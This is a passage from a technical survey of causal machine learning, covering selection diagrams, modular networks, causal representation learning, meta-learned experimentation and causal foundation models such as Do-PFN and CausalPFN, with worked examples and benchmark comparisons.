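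On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, the method was 76% accurate, about as good as shape alone allows, while ERM, IRM and the other established methods scored about 10%. None of the methods used labels from the test environment to choose settings. The gains on ordinary images were smaller or absent. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the method averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% for ERM and 68.7% for the best other method. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 84.6%, compared with 85.5% for ERM. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that drawing style in PACS partly changes how an image relates to its label, which their diagram rules out.

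The method also assumes closure, meaning that every transplanted representation matches some input that occurs in the other population. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that if the match is off by a distance of at most ε, the best achievable worst-case loss rises by at most (K/δ) · ε, where K limits how fast the predictor's output can change and δ is the lowest probability it may give any answer. With K = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the rise is at most 0.2. A small violation therefore does limited damage, but the learner cannot test the assumption for the new population or measure ε until it has data from that population.

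### When nobody is sure of the diagram

All these methods depend on a diagram that analysts rarely know. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, and that this knowledge may be only partial. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 papers on methods for building clinical prediction models that work in new populations. They describe causal methods such as selection diagrams as "rarely used in practice" and suggest that lack of awareness may be one reason. The difficulty of defending a particular diagram is probably another.

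Pearl and Bareinboim reply that the analysis at least shows what knowledge the task requires and how much the conclusion depends on the missing knowledge. A sensitivity analysis can measure that dependence. The estimated effect of 22 points in the city where 40% of people are young assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If the effect in each age group could differ by up to 5 points between the cities, the average effect would lie between 17 and 27 points. A health service that considers the treatment worthwhile above 15 points would make the same decision anywhere in that range, and would have to reconsider only if the difference could exceed 7 points.

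An analyst who can't choose between diagrams can calculate the answer under each. In the fluency example the answers were 16 and 24.4 points, so the same health service could go ahead without finding out which diagram was right. If its threshold were 20 points, it would need to find out, and could do so by surveying ages in the new city.

An analyst who is unsure which mechanisms differ can also compute bounds, adding an S node wherever one might. Each added node either widens the range of possible answers or leaves it unchanged, so adding too many may make the range too wide to guide a decision. Leaving out a node that belongs there is more dangerous, because the range may then be narrow and exclude the true answer. The standard definition also assumes that both populations have the same arrows, so a missing arrow or an overlooked hidden cause can make the bounds wrong however many S nodes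 the analyst adds.

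## Building models from separate mechanisms and causal variables

An analyst who draws a selection diagram states which mechanisms may change. Designers of learning systems usually can't specify this, but they can assume that the data come from separate mechanisms and that few of these change at once. They can then build a model from parts that correspond to the mechanisms, so that only the affected parts need retraining after a change. This puts the inductive bias in the model's structure, whereas IRM and similar methods put it in the training objective.

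### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues base this approach on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Formally, the second condition means that the shortest computer program describing two mechanisms is no shorter than the shortest programs for each combined. The principle applies to mechanisms rather than variables, so smoking and cancer can be strongly correlated even if the mechanisms behind them are independent.

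From this principle they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that stores the probability of temperature given altitude can therefore reuse that part in the other country, while one that stores the probability of altitude given temperature can't.

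The lung clinic shows how large the difference can be. The absurd graph that starts with weight loss and ends with dusty work fits the clinic's data as well as the true graph does, and each needs nine probabilities to describe the clinic. In the town without dusty trades, the true graph needs one new number, the share of people in dusty work. The absurd graph needs nine, including these four:

| Probability in the absurd graph | Clinic | Town |
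|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 14.5% | 11.4% |
| Cancer, given weight loss | 37% | 15% |
| Smoking, given cancer | 78% | 43% |
| Dusty work, given smoking and cancer | 91% | 0% |

These numbers also give information about one another. If we know that only the amount of dusty work has changed, we can calculate the other eight from the new rate of weight loss.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes this saving as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models. However, the hypothesis is only a claim about what usually happens, and exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a hospital that replaces its records system may change how staff record every variable at once.

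### Which model adapts faster

A causal model should need fewer examples to adapt to a change if it has fewer parameters to relearn. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested this with two variables, A and B, where A caused B and each had ten possible values. One model stored P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stored P(B) and P(A | B). With plenty of training data, both described the original distribution equally well. The researchers then replaced P(A) with a new random distribution, left P(B | A) unchanged, and trained both models further on examples from the resulting joint distribution. They tried 100 original distributions, with 100 changes to each.

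The causal model adapted faster, with the largest lead in the first 10 to 20 examples, but with enough examples both models became equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues explain the lead by the number of parameters that had to be updated. The causal model had to update only the nine free probabilities in P(A), while the reverse model had to update the 99 in P(B) and P(A | B). Bengio and colleagues also prove that the average gradient is zero for any part of the causal model that is already correct and whose mechanism has not changed, so further training tends to change it little.

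They then used adaptation speed to find the causal direction. The learner starts with a 50% belief that A causes B. After each short run of examples from a new distribution, it compares how well the two models predicted the examples while adapting. If the A → B model gave the examples three times the probability that the B → A model did, Bayes' rule would raise the belief from 50% to 75%, and the learner moves its belief part of the way there. The belief approached 100% within 500 runs, although nobody told the learner which variable had changed.

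Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found the explanation incomplete, because the speed of gradient descent does not generally depend on how many parameters need updating. Their bound depends on how far the parameters have to move:

expected error after T examples ≤ (d/c + cB²) / (2√T).

Here d is the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones, c sets the step size and B limits the size of the gradients. Only d differs between the two models.

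A small example shows how this can favour either direction. Suppose X and Y each take the value 0 or 1, X causes Y, X is 1 half the time, and Y matches X 90% of the time. Each model stores its probabilities as log odds. The table gives d for two changes.

| Change | Causal model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| X is now 1 in 80% of cases | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Someone sets Y to 1 in 80% of cases, regardless of X | 13.5 | 11.6 |

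When someone sets Y, both models have to unlearn the connection between X and Y, which accounts for 9.7 of the distance in each. The causal model must also store the new distribution of Y twice, once for each value of X, while the reverse model stores it once.

Le Priol and colleagues prove that when each variable has K values and the cause changes, d is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model. If someone sets the effect, Y, the causal model is closer only when the new distribution of Y lies within a certain distance of a point determined by the old one. In simulations with 20 values per variable, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model did after changes to the effect. The causal model's lead was larger, so it was also faster on average across equal numbers of both changes.

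Those simulations drew distributions as Bengio and colleagues had. This method leaves a trace of the causal direction in the original data, because the effect's values tend to be more evenly spread than the cause's. When Le Priol and colleagues drew distributions without this trace, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect. Adaptation speed is therefore an unreliable guide to causal direction unless the learner knows, or can work out, which variable changed.

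Other work also suggests a modest advantage. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) gives a case in which the two directions adapt equally fast, because the change affects only the distribution of a sensitive attribute that both models store in the same way. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compares networks with several structures and reports that the causal ones adapted slightly faster than the other structured ones. They also overfitted less to the few new examples, and their updates were concentrated in the modules for the changed mechanisms. This may matter more than speed for a system that must keep old knowledge while learning something new.

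### Networks made of modules

In these experiments the researchers gave each model its factorisation. Goyal and Bengio propose biases that might lead a neural network to find a similar structure itself. Besides sparse shifts, several of these biases directly concern causality. The network should represent objects and their attributes, and each function it learns should depend on only a few of them. These functions should also be reusable, so that a rule for how a ball falls applies to every ball in the scene. They say that how to implement and combine these biases efficiently in one system remains largely an open question.

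In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built a network of this kind for sequences such as video. In a standard recurrent network, every part of the memory can affect every other part at each step. It could represent six unrelated processes in separate parts of its memory only if five-sixths of the connections had a weight of exactly zero, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Goyal and colleagues instead divided the memory into modules, each with its own weights.

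At each step, every module computes attention scores that measure how relevant each part of the input is to its current state. The input includes an empty entry, and the modules that give it the least attention become active. Only active modules read the input and update their memory. They can then use attention to read from the other modules.

In one test, networks had to reproduce a short sequence of characters after a gap. They were trained with gaps of 50 steps. With gaps of 200 steps, the modular network still made no measurable error, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, failed badly and a transformer did somewhat worse than it had at 50. This result may have little to do with causal mechanisms, because a module that stays inactive during the gap can't lose what it has stored.

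Another test trained networks to read handwritten digits pixel by pixel at 14 × 14 resolution, then raised the resolution. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM of the same size | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
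| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The gain is large with four active modules but disappears with five, so a user who could not test on the new resolution would not know how many to activate.

Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested them on scenes with six to eight. This task is closer to the causal idea, because the balls move independently except when they collide. The modular network predicted the motion better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the gap. Replacing the LSTM in a game-playing agent with the modular network also improved performance across a suite of Atari games.

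These comparisons don't show whether each module had learned a separate mechanism. To check this, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules. In one version, each example contained two inputs and a label identifying the rule that applied, and each rule added the inputs with different weights. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and the modular networks had one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four types: an ordinary network without modules, a modular network that chose modules using the whole input, one that chose them using only the rule label, and one in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

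The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, both on familiar data and after a shift, and their lead was largest when there were many rules. The networks that had to learn the assignment seldom found it. Often one module handled two rules while another did nothing, and this became more common as the number of rules grew. It happened even in networks that selected modules using only the rule label. Modular networks that learned the assignment generally outperformed ordinary networks, though often only slightly.

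Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need further biases, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly, before they specialise properly. Their experiments may understate the benefit of modules because the researchers generated new examples at every training step, and an inductive bias may help less when data are plentiful, as Goyal and Bengio point out. The researchers also did not tune the settings, which may have had the same effect.

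### Objects and new combinations

Reusable rules matter most when the number of objects varies. A traffic scene may contain one car or twenty, so a causal graph with a fixed list of variables can't describe traffic in general. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces the list with types of object. In the paper's example, the types are signals, pedestrians and cars, and one rule covers every car. A car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing, except that in 20% of cases the driver does the opposite.

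A learner cannot predict what will happen in new combinations of objects just by reusing a rule. Suppose that in all the training scenes, each car has at most one signal. The data then fit both the rule above and one under which two "walk" signals cancel out. In a new scene where a car faces two such signals and nobody is crossing, the car brakes with a probability of 80% under the original rule and 20% under the other. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that for any set of training scenes and any new combination of objects, there are two models that agree on all the training data but disagree about the new combination.

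Another of their theorems extends the causal hierarchy theorem to scenes with objects. If some type of object has at least two observed attributes, even complete observations of a scene do not determine the effects of every intervention in it. To get around both results, Ejaz and Bareinboim use a relational causal graph, which shows which attributes can affect which others and how the objects must be related. They give criteria for when a question about a new scene can be answered using such a graph. A graph that only showed which signals control which cars would not determine which rule holds in the example with two signals, because both rules have the same inputs.

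In *Toward out-of-distribution generalization through inductive biases* (2022), Moruzzi starts from how people build models to act in a changing environment. These models separate relevant from irrelevant information and help people deal with unfamiliar situations. Moruzzi follows Pearl in holding that data alone don't provide such models. She argues that inductive biases help an agent reach the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, where it intervenes in its environment as well as observing it.

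The theorems support this argument for agents that only observe. An agent that can also act has to assume less, because it can learn some effects from its own experiments. It still needs a bias to predict the results of actions it has never tried, but this doesn't show that the bias has to resemble a human one or that the agent needs separate modules.

### Finding the variables

Ejaz and Bareinboim start from variables that someone has already named. Causal representation learning instead tries to recover the causal variables from raw data, such as the pixels a camera records or the characters in a document. It assumes that hidden variables S₁, …, Sₙ follow a causal model and that a function G turns them into the observation X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), which is all the learner sees.

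Schölkopf and colleagues use sparse shifts as a clue to the hidden variables. In one of their pictures, a robot's finger moves and a cube falls. Many pixels change, but the only underlying changes are in the positions of the finger and the cube. If the camera moved instead, every pixel might change. A representation in which most events change only a few components is therefore a better candidate for the hidden variables than the pixels are.

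Without some clue of this kind, the hidden variables are not identifiable. Suppose an image depends on the size S₁ and position S₂ of an object, which are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. Define two new variables:

U = (S₁ − S₂)/√2 and V = (S₁ + S₂)/√2.

U and V are also independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. A program that draws images from U and V can first convert them back to size and position, so it produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. We therefore can't tell from images alone, however many we have, which pair is the real one. The pairs differ when someone acts on the object, because changing only its size changes both U and V.

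Non-Gaussian variables avoid this ambiguity when G is linear, but not when G can be any smooth function. We can stretch each variable's scale until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair as before, and then undo the stretching. This gives a new pair of independent variables that have the original distributions but each mix size and position. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a non-uniqueness result for nonlinear mixing in 1999. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Locatello and others as clearly demonstrating that finding the underlying variables requires assumptions or biases.

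Interventions can supply the missing information, as a theorem shows for a simple case. Suppose that the same invertible matrix G mixes n independent hidden variables into n measurements in two environments. If the second environment multiplies the variance of each hidden variable by a different factor, the hidden variables are identifiable, except for their order, signs and units.

The proof is short. We can choose units so that every hidden variable has a variance of 1 in the first environment. The covariance matrices of the measurements are then Σ₁ = GGᵀ and Σ₂ = GDGᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of the factors. It follows that

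Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = GDG⁻¹.

The learner can calculate the left-hand side from data. Its eigenvectors are the columns of G, and they are unique up to length and sign because the factors all differ.

In the example of size and position, suppose the second environment raises the variance of size to 4 and leaves position unchanged. The factors are 4 and 1, so this one change is enough to distinguish size and position, which remain independent, from the false variables U and V, which now have a correlation of 0.6. With n hidden variables, n − 1 such changes are needed if each new environment changes the variance of only one.

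The theorem assumes that no hidden variable affects another. If S₁ affects S₂ through S₂ := aS₁ + noise, the same calculation recovers S₁ and the noise but not the coefficient a. An experiment that sets S₂ at random removes the effect of S₁ on S₂, and a can then be found by comparing the experiment's data with the rest. Real images also involve nonlinear mixing, which requires further assumptions.

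Bengio and colleagues tested a small version of the problem by mixing A and B with a 45° rotation. They trained the learner to choose both a rotation and a causal direction, using how fast the resulting model adapted as the training signal. It found a rotation that separated A from B, but it only had to learn one angle, and separating the variables in an image may require millions of parameters. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), learning a complete causal model of hidden variables is difficult without extensive supervision or knowledge of the subject.

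Sometimes it isn't clear what the right variables are. Schölkopf and colleagues note that it is hard to state general conditions under which summary variables support well-defined interventions. Total cholesterol, for example, combines types of cholesterol that may affect the heart differently, so "raise total cholesterol by 10%" could describe several interventions with different results.

### Evidence from real images

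Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Mittal and colleagues used synthetic rules, and Ejaz and Bareinboim report that their neural version of the relational model outperformed non-relational networks on simulated traffic. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) was also tested on real images.

Behnam and Wang address a practical problem with the invariance methods, which is that the right condition depends on the causal structure. They consider three structures, each with its own condition. The table shows which conditions hold between the lung clinic and the town without dusty trades, for two choices of features.

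| Structure | What should stay the same | Weight loss | Smoking and dusty work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the features | The distribution of the features given the outcome | Holds | Fails |
| Features cause the outcome, and a hidden variable affects the features | The probability of the outcome given the features | Fails | Holds |
| A hidden variable affects both the outcome and one of its effects | The distribution of the features | Fails | Fails |

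A method that enforces the wrong condition may discard useful features. For example, requiring features to have the same distribution given the outcome would exclude smoking and dusty work as features. Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly a representation violates each condition. During training, it gives more weight to whichever condition the representation can meet while still predicting well.

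They prove that the method finds the right structure if that structure is one of the three and the environments differ enough to distinguish between the structures. They also assume that environments act through hidden common causes and do not directly change the relation between features and outcome. Their motivating example is a hospital where symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each have a different structure, but they define the formal problem with a single structure for the whole dataset.

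Behnam and Wang report that the method recovered the true structure in synthetic and semi-synthetic data and that, on Colored MNIST, it beat methods with a fixed condition. They also report the best accuracy to date on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, which combines several collections of photographs. These gains extend beyond synthetic data, but they need independent confirmation because earlier methods showed little or no advantage over ERM on DomainBed.

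Higher accuracy would also not show that the method had found causal variables, because nobody knows the true hidden variables behind these photographs. Researchers could test this more directly by recording a physical system they can control, such as a robot arm under a movable lamp. They could move only the lamp and check whether only one part of the representation changes.

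## Training on many causal systems

Modular networks get their causal assumptions from a designer, but a general-purpose network can acquire such assumptions by training on many systems with different causal structures. Whatever those systems have in common becomes the network's inductive bias for new ones. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Slow training on many tasks sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed while the network handles each new task using only the data it receives.

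### Learning to experiment by trial and error

In an early demonstration, *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained an agent, a recurrent network, on a new five-variable causal graph in each episode. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus a little Gaussian noise, with weights of 1 or −1. One variable without parents was always hidden, so it could confound the other four. For four steps, the agent could set a visible variable to 5 and observe the others. The environment then set a random visible variable to −5 and marked it in the agent's input. The agent picked a variable and received its value as a reward.

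Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To do better, the agent has to predict what the intervention will do. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on the reward alone and gave it no causal rules. They then froze its weights and tested it on 408 graphs whose structures did not match any training graph, even with the variables relabelled.

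In another version, the agent could not intervene during the first four steps. When it chose a variable, it saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5. It still earned more than the best possible player who knows every correlation but treats the final intervention as an observation. The whole gain came from episodes in which the variable set to −5 in the final intervention had a parent. Suppose A causes B with a weight of 1. Observing B at −5 suggests a value of −2.5 for A, but setting B to −5 leaves A at about 0.

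Agents that could intervene did only slightly better overall than these agents, but clearly better when a hidden common cause affected the variable at −5. In both versions, agents that chose which variables to examine earned more than agents that examined random ones.

The network's success with observations alone is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training graphs had so much in common. Arrows ran only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, and every variable had the same amount of noise. If the network received the variables in numerical order, it could learn the direction of every possible arrow during training and would then only have to estimate the weights in a new graph.

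The agent also had a ready-made action for setting each variable. Lansdell (2020) points out in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* that an agent in a physical environment usually lacks such actions and would have to learn which movements change one thing at a time.

### Learning to experiment from an expert's records

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned by acting. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that an agent can also learn to experiment just by studying records of an expert's experiments, provided that it can intervene after training. Suppose the expert first sets each variable in turn to find the causal structure, then uses that structure to reach a goal. The first stage is a fixed routine, so an imitator can copy it in any causal graph and get the same information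 the expert would have had. The imitator can also learn from the expert's recorded choices how to use experimental results to choose a good action.

The first test used graphs with five variables, A to E, and new weights in every episode. The agent trained on 1,277 graph structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so nothing in its design made D interchangeable with the others. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward.

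An agent could also earn some of this reward by following a simpler rule. One such rule is to repeat whichever intervention changed E most, reversing its sign if E fell. Suppose E equals −1.2D + 0.9A, except that the environment multiplies negative results by 0.2, as it did in these experiments. Without noise, setting D to 4 gives −0.96 and setting A to 4 gives 3.6, so an agent following the rule would choose A. But an agent that has learned how mechanisms work in this environment can infer that setting D to −4 would give 4.8. The trained agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched this rule or rules based on correlations.

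The agent generalised less well when trained on only 428 graph structures, and with 195 it generalised poorly and overfitted, although the smaller sets also left out more kinds of causal link. Agents that could only observe a new graph, without intervening on it, did much worse.

In a harder set of tasks, the agent saw images of objects and earned a reward for choosing the one that was unique in colour, shape or texture. Only one of these features counted in each episode, and the agent could find out which by changing objects and seeing what earned a reward. Agents learned much better when they were also trained to predict a written explanation of each result.

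Explanations could make up for missing variation in the data. In one experiment, the rewarded object in training was unique in all three features, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when different objects had the unique features, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

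Lampinen and colleagues also gave a verbal version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, the model could identify the relevant feature even if that feature had not been relevant in any example, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting after finding the answer, the model did much worse if the held-out feature was texture, the last on the expert's list.

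Pearl argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively collected data can still contain interventions, as when someone reads a scientific paper about an experiment they did not carry out. They do not claim that passive learning works as well as active learning, and they leave open whether their results extend beyond small acyclic graphs with a short list of possible experiments.

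### Causal foundation models

Often nobody can experiment, and an analyst has only observational records. A causal foundation model is a network that estimates effects from such records without retraining for each dataset. It adapts the prior-data fitted network, or PFN, whose best-known example is TabPFN. TabPFN takes a whole table of labelled cases as input and predicts the label of a new case. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, extended this from prediction to yes-or-no treatments. Their training procedure repeats four steps for millions of simulated systems:

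1. Draw a causal model ψ from a prior, which in practice is a program that generates random graphs, mechanisms and noise.
2. Simulate a table D of observational records from ψ.
3. Simulate new cases. For each one, record its features x before treatment, set the treatment to t regardless of the usual mechanism, and generate the outcome y.
4. Give the network D, x and t, and adjust its weights to raise the probability it assigns to y.

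The network never receives ψ. After training, an analyst supplies a table of real data and a new case, and the network returns a distribution over outcomes in one pass. Training needs simulated data because real records don't show what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Do-PFN is small by current standards, with 7.3 million parameters, and it trained in 48 hours on one graphics card.

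If q_θ is the network's predicted distribution, the training objective is to minimise

L(θ) = −E[log q_θ(y | do(t), x, D)],

where the average runs over everything drawn in the first three steps. To find the best possible output, fix one input (D, x, t). Many causal models could have produced it. Across all the simulations that give this input, the outcomes follow the distribution

p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(t), x, ψ) · p(ψ | x, D) dψ.

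This is the posterior prediction. It averages the predictions of all the causal models in the prior, weighting each model by its probability given the data. The expected loss for this input is then

E_p[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the network. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The network that minimises the loss therefore outputs the posterior prediction for every input, and training a real network brings it closer to that optimum.

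### The prior as inductive bias

The three causal models described earlier all produce the same Gaussian data, with a correlation of 0.8 between X and Y. Suppose the prior contains only these three, with a probability of 1/2 for "X causes Y" and 1/4 for each of the others. Any set of records is equally probable under all three, so Bayes' rule leaves these weights unchanged however many records there are. The ideal network's prediction for Y after do(X = 1) is a mixture, half centred on 0.8 and half on 0, with an overall mean of 0.4. A larger network can approximate this mixture more closely, but it can't determine which model generated the records. If the prior contained only "X causes Y", the ideal network would predict a mean of 0.8 from the same records, with no uncertainty about the causal direction.

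The first causal foundation models have different priors. Do-PFN's prior includes hidden common causes, so the network can learn to give uncertain answers when it can't identify an effect. Robertson and colleagues report that it does so, and that it is slightly underconfident when the effect is identifiable. Balazadeh and colleagues introduced CausalPFN in 2025 with a prior that excludes hidden confounding. In every system it trained on, adjusting for the measured features removes the confounding between treatment and outcome, and every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment.

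*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes a theorem by Balazadeh and colleagues about this choice. As the number of records grows, the mean of the ideal prediction converges to the true average outcome under a treatment if and only if that average is identifiable for the systems in the prior. The guarantee doesn't extend to systems outside the prior. If the lung clinic had not recorded dusty work, an ideal network with CausalPFN's prior would estimate that smoking adds 10 percentage points to the risk of cancer, when the true figure is 4. More records would narrow the range of its prediction around 10 without correcting the error.

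Training on many causal systems does not by itself produce a causal bias. TabPFN's training tables also come from random causal models, but its task is always to predict a label in the environment that produced the table. Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026), in *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, used TabPFN to predict Y in a chain X → Y → Z. Its predictions became inaccurate when the researchers changed the mechanism that generates Z, much like ERM's predictions on an earlier chain. Their own network, TabOrder, stayed accurate because it infers a causal order for each table and predicts each variable only from those before it. TabOrder chooses the order that makes the data most probable. The researchers justify this choice only for additive mechanisms without hidden common causes.

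### Results and failures

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on more than 1,000 simulated datasets from six kinds of graph. It performed about as well as methods that received the true graph, and better than standard methods that didn't. These tests favour Do-PFN because it was also trained on simulated data.

Stith and colleagues, who also develop models of this kind, compared three of them on two datasets based on a well-known study of a job-training programme. The people and their features are real, but a fitted model generates their earnings, so the true effects are known. The third network, CausalFM, has separate versions for different causal assumptions, and they used the one that assumes no hidden confounding. The T-learner in the table fits one model to treated people and another to untreated people, then takes the difference between their predictions. Inverse probability weighting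 gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for their features, and it estimates only the average effect.

| Method | Error in effects for individuals, in thousands of dollars (larger dataset, smaller dataset) | Relative error in the average effect (larger dataset, smaller dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 9.0, 14.0 | 17%, 24% |
| Do-PFN | 12.0, 20.2 | 88%, 89% |
| CausalFM | 12.3, 22.3 | 94%, 95% |
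| T-learner | 9.0, 13.7 | 28%, 4% |
| Inverse probability weighting | not applicable | 15%, 8% |

Without any tuning, CausalPFN estimated individual effects about as well as the T-learner. It took 18 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 1,800 for the T-learner. However, the size of this gap largely reflects Stith and colleagues' choice to allow 900 seconds of tuning for each of the T-learner's two models. The benchmark was also built without hidden confounding, which matches the assumption in CausalPFN's prior.

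The other two networks, Do-PFN and CausalFM, predicted average effects close to zero. Allowing for hidden confounding can shrink an estimate, as in the Gaussian example, where the mean fell from 0.8 to 0.4. That may explain part of Do-PFN's error, but it can't explain CausalFM's, because the prior of the tested version excludes hidden confounding too.

Do-PFN's broader prior can be an advantage in other settings. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) includes a front-door test, in which a hidden variable confounds treatment and outcome but a measured variable transmits the treatment's whole effect. In the default conditions, Do-PFN scored 0.37 and CausalPFN 0.49. These figures are presumably errors, since they rise as the conditions become more severe, so lower is better. A network that applied the front-door formula explicitly did much better than both, scoring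 0.23. When the measured features removed the confounding, CausalPFN did better than Do-PFN, scoring 0.21 against 0.36.

Stith and colleagues review several other problems. Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) found that the priors of some of these networks bias their estimates of average effects, perhaps because the simulated systems contain too little confounding. Mourao and colleagues (2026) found signs that CausalPFN's intervals contain the true effect too rarely, though Mourao's team may not have calibrated the network first. Ham and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that arise when an analyst includes a feature measured after treatment. Some remedies give the network more causal information. Reuter and colleagues (2026), for instance, let the analyst state which variables directly or indirectly cause which others, and report sizeable gains even when this knowledge is incomplete. Stith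 and colleagues know of no published research on what makes a good prior for a causal foundation model.

### Predictive networks inside causal estimators

If the measured features remove all confounding, estimating an average effect reduces to prediction, and a network without any causal training may be enough. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, a work in progress that has not yet gone through peer review, tested this with TabPFN and a similar network called Mitra. The networks supplied two predictions. One is μ̂ₐ(x), the expected outcome for someone with features x and treatment a, where a is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people. The other is π̂(x), the probability that such a person receives treatment. A standard estimator then averages this quantity over all the records:

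μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + a·(y − μ̂₁(x)) / π̂(x) − (1 − a)·(y − μ̂₀(x)) / (1 − π̂(x)).

The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the errors in the predicted outcomes. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer if either kind of prediction is accurate.

In the first set of simulations, Weckstein and colleagues used four confounders and samples of 200, 1,200 and 5,000 records. They report the following results for a closely related estimator, averaged over the sample sizes unless noted. When simple equations linked the confounders to treatment and outcome, ordinary regression had a bias of 0.3% of the true effect, compared with 1–2% for the PFNs. In a harder version, where the methods received only distorted measurements of the confounders, the bias was 18–30% for regression and for ensembles that included it, 15% for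 the best conventional ensemble, and under 10% for the PFNs. The PFNs' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 90–91% of the time, compared with 66% for that ensemble. With 5,000 records, TabPFN's bias in the harder version fell below 2%.

Better prediction improved the effect estimates in simulations that had no hidden confounding. TabPFN did worst with 200 records, when the researchers used the same records as its input and to estimate the effect. Even in the simple version, its intervals then contained the true effect only 66% of the time, probably because TabPFN reproduced the treatment labels it had been given, which made its treatment probabilities too extreme. Analysts can reduce this problem with cross-fitting, in which the predictions for each record come from a model that was not given that record.

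*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* gives similar evidence. When the measured features removed the confounding, TabPFN with a doubly robust method scored 0.14, compared with CausalPFN's 0.21. Both approaches assume that there is no hidden confounding. An analyst who combines the parts has to choose the formula, and that assumption with it, while someone who runs CausalPFN may make it without knowing.

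## Causal assumptions of people and of language models

Causal foundation models get their assumptions from a simulator that somebody wrote. People get theirs from evolution and experience, and language models get theirs from text. These assumptions matter most when there are few cases to learn from. Cognitive scientists have long asked how people can "learn so much from so little", as Ambuehl and colleagues put it.

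### How people learn from a few events

A child who presses a switch and sees a lamp light up needs only one or two repetitions to conclude that the switch controls the lamp. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) attribute this fast learning to the fit between people's assumptions and their surroundings.

One assumption is that causes come before their effects. Time order can still mislead a learner when two events share a hidden cause. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both.

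People also treat their own actions as experiments. Someone who flips a lamp switch at an arbitrary moment comes close to performing do(X = x), because whatever prompted the decision is unlikely to affect the lamp in any other way. Lange and Kording point out that if an agent can act, it often does not need to infer causes from passive observation, which is much harder. The assumption fails when whatever prompted the action also affects the outcome. In an example from Ambuehl and colleagues, a firm that advertises heavily every December credits the campaign for holiday sales that it might have made anyway.

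Stable categories let people reuse what they have learned. Someone who knows that a cup holds water expects the same of a bowl, without testing it. Lange and Kording find such analogies awkward to express in standard causal models, which have a fixed list of variables. The relational models of Ejaz and Bareinboim partly address this by giving all objects of one type the same rule.

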